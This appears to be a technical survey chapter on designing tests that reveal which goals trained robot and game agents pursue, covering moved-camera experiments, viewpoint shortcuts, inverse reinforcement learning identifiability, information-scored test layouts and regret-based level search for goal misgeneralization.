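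## Moved cameras in robot tests

When a robot arm returns to where the ketchup used to stand, its target could be a point relative to its base, a point in the room or a point in the camera image. Moving the camera changes only the ketchup's position in the image, while moving the ketchup across the table changes its position in all three frames of reference.

Engineers sometimes choose the coordinate frame a robot uses to locate its target. The controller in *Visually Guided Object Grasping* (2023) moves a gripper to a set position in a fixed camera's image. If someone moved the camera without updating that position, the gripper would end up somewhere else on the table. The system in *Indirect Object-to-Robot Pose Estimation from an External Monocular RGB Camera* (2020) instead works out the object's position in the robot's coordinates. While someone carried the camera around the room, the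 robot's gripper hovered close enough to grasp the object about 60 per cent of the time. Nobody chooses the frame for a trained policy, so researchers have to test which one it uses.

### How far an object moves in the image

A simple camera model gives the pixel column u in which an object appears:

u = fX/Z + c

X is how far the object lies to the right of the camera's axis, and Z is how far in front of the camera. The focal length f and the column c where the axis meets the image are in pixels, as in *Object Servoing of Differential-Drive Robots* (2021).

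A camera looks straight down at a table from 1 metre above it, with a focal length of f = 500 pixels and its image centre at column c = 320. A mug 10 cm to the right of the camera's axis appears in column 500 × 0.1/1 + 320 = 370. If the camera moves 10 cm to the right, the mug is directly below it and appears in column 320, which is 50 pixels further left, even though the mug hasn't moved on the table.

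An object 2 metres away would shift by only 25 pixels, so moving a camera shifts objects by different amounts depending on their distance, unlike sliding the whole picture sideways. Turning the camera by about 6 degrees shifts an object near the centre of this image by roughly 50 pixels, whatever its distance.

### Why a miss is hard to interpret

Suppose the arm always found the mug in column 370 during training and misses it after the camera moves. The arm may have an image-frame location goal, which is to bring its gripper to column 370. Or it may be seeking the mug, but its mapping from image to movement no longer works. With a single fixed camera, a policy can learn to respond to an object in column 320 by reaching for the point below the camera's original position. After the camera moves, that rule sends the arm to the wrong place even if the policy locates the mug correctly in the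 image. Flipping the image without also flipping the controls causes a similar problem.

Success in a moved-camera test is also ambiguous. If only the camera has moved, an arm that returns to the mug's training position relative to its base will pick up the mug without looking for it.

A better design adds a second test in which the mug moves with the camera. If both move 10 cm to the right, the mug is in a new place but still appears in column 370. If only the camera moves, the mug stays in place but appears in a different column. The table shows where the gripper would close, in centimetres to the right of the point below the camera's original position.

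| What the policy does | Only the camera moves (mug at 10) | Camera and mug move (mug at 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the mug and allows for the camera's new position | 10 | 20 |
| Finds the mug but uses the old mapping | 0 | 10 |
| Brings the gripper to column 370 | 20 | 20 |
| Goes to the mug's training place | 10 | 10 |

The two tests together distinguish all four policies. When only the camera moves, the arm with the old mapping misses to the left of the mug, while the arm with the image-frame goal misses to the right. Both count as failures in a success rate, so experimenters need to record where the gripper closes, as Zhang and colleagues did. They should also repeat the tests with the camera moved to the left, which should make each arm miss on the opposite side. A policy that can't locate the mug would scatter its misses instead.

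The third row assumes that the policy can see its gripper and steer it to column 370. If it instead uses the old mapping to convert that column to a place on the table, it will always close the gripper at 10, like a policy that remembers the place. Separating a place in the room from a place relative to the robot's base requires moving the robot as well, which neither test does.

Nobody seems to have published this pair of tests with the object's pixel position held fixed, though a small experiment would be easy to miss. Several larger studies have moved cameras without this control.

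### Ten models with a moved camera

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, including moving the camera and changing the arm's initial joint angles. They tested ten models, with these success rates:

| Model | Original tasks | Camera moved | Starting pose changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
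| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites | 97.6% | 57.9% | 30.6% |
| Pi-0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| Pi-0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 4.0% | 41.1% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.3% | 30.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% |

Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice as far from the scene, moved it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees. At twice the distance, an object that was 50 pixels from the centre of the image is 25 pixels from it and looks half as big. A policy could fail there simply because it can't recognise the object.

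Fei and colleagues moved only the camera that watches the scene from outside. Many arms have a second camera on the wrist, and OpenVLA-OFT did much better with one than without. A policy can still succeed after a camera shift by relying less on the camera that moved. When they replaced the outside view with a black image and kept the wrist view, three models still succeeded in 43.0 to 67.3 per cent of episodes. Success after a camera shift therefore doesn't prove that a policy has adapted to the new viewpoint.

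The supplement to the conference version, *LIBERO-Plus* (2026), gives the results for each suite. With the camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 88.3 per cent of Spatial tasks and 38.9 per cent of Object tasks. The version trained on all four suites together did better on Object (70.2 per cent) than on Spatial (55.3 per cent).

The supplement also includes examples in which the arm misjudges the target's position after a camera shift. These errors are consistent with a lost mapping, but an arm with an image-frame goal might make the same ones, and the success rates don't show which way the arms missed. In another experiment, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.30 per cent of trials with only the camera changed, 71.75 per cent with only the layout changed, and 35.95 per cent with both changed. The two changes were independent, so this wasn't the matched test either.

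### Does retraining show that the mapping was lost?

Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds and other features. On their final benchmark, this model succeeded 92.8 per cent of the time with a moved camera, compared with 55.6 per cent for the version trained on all four suites of ordinary LIBERO. The model can evidently learn to act from many viewpoints. But training on varied demonstrations also penalises a goal defined by position in the image, because the target no longer appears at the same pixel. The extra training could therefore have repaired the model's mapping from images to actions, changed its goal or done both.

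In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted only a model's visual features to a new camera viewpoint and left the rest of the network unchanged. Their method used 4.7 million adjustable parameters and had a higher average success rate than a version of Pi-0.5 adapted with 467 million. This suggests that the part of the network that produces movements still works after a camera shift if it receives suitable input.

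Successfully adapting a policy to a moved camera doesn't settle what the policy seeks. If the adaptation gives the rest of the network features similar to those from the old view, a policy that seeks a mug will succeed again, but so will one that seeks the mug's old position in the image. Experimenters could distinguish the two by adapting the policy with the mug in its training place and then moving the mug.

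### Changing the arm's starting pose

Changing the arm's starting pose, while leaving the object and the outside camera in place, is like moving the start in a maze. It mainly tests for a displacement goal or a memorised sequence of movements. LIBERO's actions are changes in the gripper's pose, so an arm that repeated its training movements from a start 5 cm to the left would end up 5 cm to the left of the object. An arm seeking the object or the object's usual place would correct for the difference.

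The models ranked differently when the robot's starting pose changed than when the camera moved. UniVLA did best with a changed starting pose but was among the worst with a moved camera. Pi-0-FAST did best with a moved camera but succeeded in only about a quarter of episodes from a changed start. The wrist camera didn't help with changed starts, as OpenVLA-OFT scored slightly higher without it. Extra training on varied scenes raised the score from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent, a smaller gain than with moved cameras, which is unsurprising because the added demonstrations didn't vary the starting pose.

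Fei and colleagues also give this test's results as success rates, so it isn't clear how many arms missed by the same distance that their starting position had moved. The others may have failed because their training never included such poses. Newer models do far better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2 per cent success from changed starting poses, 6.5 points above its best competitor, but says that its method does not by itself solve changes of viewpoint.

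### Reading the camera's position from the background

To reach an object in a camera image, a robot arm's policy has to infer where the camera is relative to the arm's base. If the robot is always bolted to the same spot on a table, the policy can infer this from how the table appears in the image. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied this cue in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* by training policies with many camera positions and no wrist camera. Varying the camera position in training rules out a goal of reaching a fixed pixel, because that pixel shows a different place in each view.

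Six simulated tasks each had two versions. In the fixed version, the robot always had the same position relative to the table and floor. In the randomised version, the robot's position and orientation on the table varied, and so did the table's on the floor. A type of policy called ACT did worse in the randomised version of every task.

Jiang and colleagues then gave the policies the camera's position directly. For each pixel, they added six numbers describing the line of sight through it: a direction d and a moment m = p × d, where p is any point on the line. The choice of p doesn't affect m, because moving p along the line adds a multiple of d, and d × d = 0. The policy therefore has each pixel's line of sight whatever the background shows. ACT gained most from this in the randomised version, which fits the idea that it had been getting some of the same information from the fixed background.

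Success rose in all 18 combinations of six tasks and three types of policy. ACT's success at lifting an object rose from 33.6 to 60.6 per cent. Some gains were 1 percentage point or less and could be due to chance. The gains support the lost-mapping explanation for these policies, since information about the camera should help a policy that selects the right target but gets its position wrong.

The evidence that policies use the background is less direct, because the randomised version may also be harder for other reasons. A more direct test would train a policy in the fixed version, then turn the table and floor by 20 degrees while leaving the robot, the object and the camera in place. A policy that relied entirely on the table to locate the camera would reach about 20 degrees off course, while one that used the visible parts of the robot would still reach the object.

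In tests with a real robot, Jiang and colleagues covered the background with green cloth to remove these cues, and information about the camera again helped in every task. They didn't report the same tests with the cloth removed, which would have shown how much the robot normally relies on the background.

The policies did best when each action was a change in the gripper's pose, and noticeably worse when it was an absolute pose or absolute joint angles. A plausible reason is that a policy can choose a small correction by comparing the positions of the gripper and the object in the image, whereas an absolute pose requires coordinates relative to the robot's base.

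### When the viewpoint identifies the task

A policy can also learn to choose its task from the camera's position. In a real-robot experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025), all the demonstrations of one task came from viewpoint A and all those of another came from viewpoint B. When Pi-0, trained on both, received the second task's instruction but saw the scene from viewpoint A, it carried out the first task. This resembles the scene shortcut, with the destination depending on the viewpoint.

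After a camera shift, an arm like this could fail by moving accurately to a different object, the one that matches its goal from the new viewpoint. This could happen even if the arm has no image-frame goal and has kept its mapping from camera images to movements. Experimenters would notice this only if they recorded which object the arm reached.

Xing and colleagues measure the link between viewpoint and task with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sets of demonstrations with no viewpoints or tasks in common, it is

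4/(C + 4).

C measures the variety of viewpoints and tasks within each set by summing their entropies in bits. With one viewpoint and one task per set, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each set, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the result is one third. A useful shortcut can therefore remain even when the value is low, because the viewpoint still always shows which four tasks are possible.

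In simulation, Xing and colleagues paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and another range with another set, then swapped the pairings for the test. This is the closest published experiment to the matched design, although it doesn't keep the object at the same pixel. Widening the ranges of viewpoints or bringing them closer together reduced reliance on the shortcut. But when they increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own, the success rate of a small model called MiniVLA on the swapped pairings fell to zero.

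The real-robot experiments included two ways of breaking the link. A person scored how strongly the arm followed the shortcut, with 0 meaning not at all.

| Training of Pi-0 | Shortcut score | Success with exchanged viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Each task from one viewpoint | 0.6 | 20% |
| Added a third object, shown from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Added artificial images of each task from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

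The third object is a useful control because its demonstrations never showed the original tasks from their missing viewpoints. But they did include evidence that the viewpoint doesn't determine the task, and they gave the arm practice at moving accurately from both viewpoints.

### Views centred on the agent

Researchers working on games had earlier tried to remove such cues by changing the agent's view. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, agents played a simplified version of Zelda in which the character starts in the middle of a map without walls and must fetch a key and reach a door. Both were always to the left of the character in training and to the right in the test. Agents with every type of view won practically all the training levels, but their test results differed:

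| View | Test levels won |
|---|---|
| Whole map, unchanged | 0.0% |
| Centred on the character | 3.8% |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9% |
| Rotated so that the character faces up | 70.5% |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0% |
| Centred, cropped and rotated | 62.9% |

As in CoinRun, centring the view rules out a goal fixed in the image, but the map's left stays on the left of the image, so the agent can still learn to go left. Rotating the view as the character turns prevents this, because the map's left then appears in different directions.

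At first, the agents won almost no test levels even with a centred, cropped and rotated view. The drawing of the character rotated with the map, so the agents could use it to tell which way was left on the unrotated map. Replacing the character with a plain square removed this cue. An agent-centred view prevents a location or direction goal only if nothing else in the input reveals the frame of reference that the view removes.

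Rotation also makes the test less informative about the agent's goals, because the agent sees nearly the same picture whether it faces a key on the left or one on the right. It can pass the test levels without having learned to prefer keys to anything else that usually lies in the same part of its view. Researchers could test for that preference by moving the key relative to the character's heading, or by putting a decoy where the key usually appears.

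A fixed place on the table has no fixed pixel in the image from a robot's wrist camera, because the camera moves with the arm. But many policies also receive the arm's joint angles, which reveal where the gripper is relative to the base. A policy can therefore seek a fixed location while appearing to rely on the wrist camera. *Atomic Policy* (2026) does something similar by design. It stores the target as a point in the robot's base frame and draws that point in the wrist image, even when something hides the target. Moving the outside camera would not reveal a base-frame goal in a trained policy, but moving the object or the robot's base could.

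## Choosing test levels systematically

Researchers have designed most tests by hand, to compare explanations they already had in mind. A more systematic approach is to calculate which level would best distinguish between a list of possible goals. Another is to have a program search for levels in which the agent gets much less reward than it could.

### What experiments can and cannot settle

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an experimenter who chooses the environments in which an agent acts and tries to work out the agent's rewards from its behaviour. The agent has a hidden reward for each state of the environment and always behaves optimally.

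Some ambiguity remains whatever the experimenter does. The experimenter can't determine the scale of the rewards, which is harmless, or detect a fixed amount added to every reward. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. The experimenter also can't rule out a reward that is equal in all states, since an agent with that reward has no reason to prefer any action and might do anything.

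Better-chosen environments can remove the other kind, experimental unidentifiability. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to square x and stays there. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y when doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding too. In one layout, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8, as in Amin and Singh's simulations, then y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of x.

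### Finding the rewards in about 20 experiments

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over how actions lead from one state to another needs only O(log(d/ε)) experiments. Here d is the number of states, and ε is the largest error allowed in any reward after rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1. Their method has two stages:

1. **Find the best and worst states.** The agent chooses between staying in one state and moving to another. Each experiment makes many such comparisons at once and halves the number of candidates, like a round of a knockout tournament.
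2. **Place every other state between them.** In each state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. If it stays, the state is worth at least 1 − α. The experimenter then adjusts α to halve the range of possible values.

With 100 states and an allowed error of 0.01, this takes about 7 experiments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 to place the rest.

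Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who has a limited set of environments. Their greedy method always picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards. The number of experiments it needs is within a logarithmic factor of the number needed by the best possible strategy.

Simulations of this method used 10 by 10 mazes where the experimenter could change only the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The error below is the largest for any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

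| Mazes used | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Best single maze | more than 5 |
| 25 random mazes | 0.97 |
| 16 mazes chosen greedily | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes chosen greedily | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is almost the whole reward of a minor square, so even 25 random mazes can fail to reveal a minor goal. These figures assume that the experimenter sees what the agent would do from every square, which a single run does not show.

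### Agents that break the assumptions

The guarantee depends on optimal behaviour, one stable reward and free choice of environments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) relaxes the first condition by studying agents whose choices are partly random but favour better actions in a known way. Observing these agents in sufficiently different environments, or with two discount rates, can resolve the ambiguity. But an agent that gets lost in an unfamiliar maze may not make the random mistakes this theory assumes.

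The definition of a state also limits which goals the method can find. In Amin and Singh's mazes, each state is a square, so the method can find only rewards for being in particular places. To represent the goal of reaching a coin wherever it is, the state would have to include the coin's position too. A corridor of 11 cells would then have 121 states instead of 11.

Context-dependent goals are harder to handle. The maze agent that sometimes sought cheese and sometimes headed up and right might still have one stable reward, since the agent in the x and y example has one and also switches targets when the distances change. But suppose an agent seeks the end wall when that wall is solid and runs right when the wall is passable. If the states don't include the type of wall, one reward may fit every experiment so far but not the next one. With enough experiments, perhaps only rewards that are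 the same in every state will still fit, which would suggest that the assumptions are wrong.

If the state includes the type of wall, one reward function can describe both goals. The experimenter then has to test each type of wall separately, because behaviour at solid walls provides no information about rewards at passable ones. Amin and Singh's result doesn't help identify which features of a level need separate tests.

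### Scoring the corridor layouts

The four corridor layouts can be scored by how much each is expected to reveal. If the five goals are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If every goal leads to a definite end cell, the expected information is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the agent ends at cell i.

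In layout A, an agent with the object goal ends at cell 0 and an agent with any of the other four goals ends at cell 10. The calculation is therefore

H = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.46 + 0.26 = 0.72 bits.

The same calculation works for the other layouts and for the mirrored corridors.

| Layout | Goals that remain tied | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| A: coin moved | location, direction, landmark and displacement | 0.72 bits |
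| B: start moved | object, location, direction and landmark | 0.72 bits |
| Mirrored | object and landmark; location, direction and displacement | 0.97 bits |
| C: coin moved, wall passable | location, landmark and displacement | 1.37 bits |
| Mirrored and extended | object and landmark | 1.92 bits |
| D: start, coin and wall moved, wall passable | none | 2.32 bits |

The combined score of two layouts can be less than the sum of their separate scores. Layout A adds no information after C, because C already separates the object goal from the rest. Layout B adds 0.55 bits after C, bringing the total to 1.92 bits, but the location and landmark goals remain tied. Amin and Singh's proof that greedy choices work well also relies on these diminishing returns.

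Equal probabilities are only a starting point. Brown and Young set out to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained, and such predictions, if reliable, could supply better probabilities. If the direction goal had a probability of 80 per cent and each of the others 5 per cent, layout A would provide only 0.29 bits of information and layout C 0.88.

### Noise, lost competence and missing goals

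These scores apply only if the agent always ends where its goal predicts. Suppose that in layout A it ends at the wrong one of the two cells in 20 per cent of runs. The probability of ending at cell 0 is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which corresponds to 0.90 bits of uncertainty about the end cell. Of this, 0.72 bits come from the agent's mistakes and would remain even if its goal were known. One run therefore provides 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18 bits about the goal, compared with 0.72 bits if the agent made no mistakes. The two 0.72 figures match only because both involve a 20–80 split.

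Visible failures do less harm. If the agent wanders until time runs out in 20 per cent of runs, whatever its goal, experimenters can discard those runs and still get an average of 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.58 bits per run.

A loss of competence can also change which layout is best. Suppose the agent acts competently in 90 per cent of runs in layout C but only 50 per cent in layout D, because D is furthest from training. If the failures are visible, C provides 1.23 bits per run and D provides 1.16.

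The scores also depend on the list of goals. Suppose we add the goal of seeking the end wall when it is solid and running right when it is passable. In layout D, an agent with this goal ends at cell 20, like one with the direction goal. The mirrored corridor distinguishes the two goals because its solid end wall is on the left. With the original five goals, running the mirrored corridor after D would have added no information.

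Some agents follow rules that few people would think of. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Its policy was a decision tree, which people can read directly. The agent had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which in practice meant following the wall. Tests designed to show whether the agent sought the goal square or the corner could easily have missed this.

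### Searching for levels where an unintended goal fails

A search based on regret doesn't need a list of goals, because it uses only the intended reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study how to use such a search in training. They write V^R(π; θ) for the reward that a policy π is expected to earn in level θ under the intended goal R, with later rewards counting for less. They call an unintended goal, such as reaching the usual corner, a proxy goal and write it as R̃. They then define two kinds of level:

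- A level is **non-distinguishing** if every policy that is optimal for R̃ is also optimal for R.
- A level is **C-distinguishing** if some policy that is optimal for R̃ falls more than C short of the best possible reward under R.

Whether a level is distinguishing depends on the proxy. Layout B of the corridor, which changes only the start, distinguishes the object goal from the displacement goal but not from the location goal.

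A distinguishing level isn't always a separating test. Suppose walls cut off the corner but the mouse can still reach the cheese. Every policy is then equally good for an agent that wants to reach the corner, including policies that avoid the cheese. This makes the level distinguishing, but we can't predict from the corner goal what the mouse will do.

Regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns:

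G^R(π; θ) = max V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. A skilled agent that seeks the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but has high regret when the cheese is within reach somewhere else. An adversary, meaning a program that searches for high regret, can therefore find levels with the cheese elsewhere without knowing that the agent seeks the corner.

Regret also gives a standard for judging whether a reward is low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires both goal-directed behaviour and low reward, but that they formally define only goal-directed behaviour.

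Searching for low reward instead of high regret tends to find impossible levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a cheese maze, the mouse had no route to the cheese in about 80 per cent of the levels the search collected, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary training levels. The agents didn't learn to perform well in ordinary levels. Every policy has zero regret in an impossible level, so a search for high regret doesn't favour such levels.

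### Two theorems about training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues first consider training that maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. A share α of levels is C-distinguishing in training, and a larger share, β, in later use. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Total reward in a level ranges from 0 to 1, and training may produce any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best.

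Their Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, training may produce a policy π that pursues the proxy optimally in later use and satisfies

V^R(π; Λ) < max V^R(π′; Λ) − βC,

where Λ is the mix of levels in later use. In training, this policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, it loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.72 in later use. As with Friedl and colleagues' lemma, this shows what training can produce, not how often it will.

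Theorem 2 is about training that minimises the largest regret an adversary can cause. If a policy π comes within ε of the smallest possible value, then for every mix of levels Λ,

V^R(π; Λ) ≥ max V^R(π′; Λ) − ε.

When the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy trained to within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen, including the mix it meets in later use.

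The guarantee doesn't cover levels outside the adversary's range, and it is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level. If a coin could be out of sight on either side, the best first move in one level would be wrong in another, so no policy could avoid regret in both. Training might also leave smaller regrets in other levels, because reducing them would not lower the maximum.

### Three maze games

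To test these ideas, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in which a mouse moves around a 13 by 13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training and tested the agents on 256 levels, most of them distinguishing. The last column of the table gives roughly the share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed to produce an agent that pursued the intended goal.

| Game | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
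|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | cheese and dish on one square | cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In CoinRun, 2 per cent was enough to make the failure much rarer. None of these figures is a general threshold. In the dish game, for example, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used one copy of each, ordinary training was fairly reliable even with very few distinguishing levels.

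Longer training helped a little. In the dish game, when 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of these levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The regret-based methods trained the agent on a changing store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret. One, PLR, could store only levels from the ordinary generator, while another, ACCEL, also edited stored levels to make similar ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried each method with two estimates of the best possible reward. The practical estimate was the highest reward the agent had earned in a level, and the exact one was calculated from the maze.

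When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked with 1 per cent distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed 10 per cent. ACCEL with the exact calculation was highly reliable in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. It worked by making the agent train on these rare levels much more often.

If the generator never produced a distinguishing level, the main versions of these methods had none to select. A version of ACCEL that could also move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, still succeeded. But an automated search is limited by what its designers let it change. For example, a search that could not make CoinRun's end wall passable would never show what the agent does beyond it.

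### When the regret estimate is wrong

In keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely earns a high reward there by chance. Suppose the agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. The practical estimate treats one chest as the best possible result, so the regret appears to be zero when it is actually two chests' worth of reward. The search then skips a level that the agent needs.

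Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels. They propose a new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, and a new level generator, which together consistently outperformed existing methods. They aim to improve performance in new levels generally, so the keys-and-chests experiment would be worth repeating with their estimate.

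*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) does not estimate regret, because calculating it exactly requires the optimal policy. It instead favours levels that the agent solves some of the time. This is a sensible way to teach skills, but it could miss an unintended goal. An agent that always goes to the corner never solves a level where the cheese is well off its route, so this method might give that level low priority.

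### Maps of 122 cheese positions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mapped how agents in the corner game performed with the cheese in different places. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed and made 122 levels, one for each available cheese position. They coloured each square by the average reward the agent earned with the cheese there.

Agents generally succeeded at more positions when training included more distinguishing levels or used a more advanced search. But on some maps, an otherwise successful agent did badly at certain positions. An average over random levels would hide these failures, just as the 71 per cent success rate in the earlier cheese mazes hid the effect of distance.

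Each map shows one agent in one maze, and the researchers mapped only the first of eight training runs for each method. A blind spot might therefore move or disappear in another run. Comparing each map with the map of an agent trained only on distinguishing levels would help identify squares that no route reaches.

The maps also show how much reward the mouse earned rather than where it ended up. A mouse that goes to the corner and one that gets stuck halfway both earn nothing, so their squares look the same. A second map, coloured by where the mouse ended up, would show whether its failures end in the same place.

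### What high regret does not reveal

In the corridor, finding a failure doesn't identify the goal behind it. In both layout A and layout D, an agent with a location, direction, landmark or displacement goal misses the coin and has almost the same high regret. Searching for high regret therefore gives little basis for choosing D over A, although D provides 2.32 bits of information about which goal the agent has and A provides only 0.72.

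An agent that seeks the cheese but gets lost also has high regret. Scoring the agent on the proxy, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, helps rule out this explanation, but only if researchers already know which proxy to check.

The method also relies on a correct reward in the unusual levels it finds. Suppose the designers of a coin game reward the agent for reaching the cell where the coin usually lies. If the coin moves, an agent that ignores it and runs to the old cell has zero regret, so the search does not flag the level.

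Regret can still help with diagnosis if experimenters run the search on a finished agent without training it further. They could keep the levels with the highest regret, record where the agent ends up in each and list the goals that fit. The information calculation would then show which level best separates those goals. An agent with the intended goal and an agent with the proxy may both earn the full reward on that level, so experimenters shouldn't choose only from levels with high regret.
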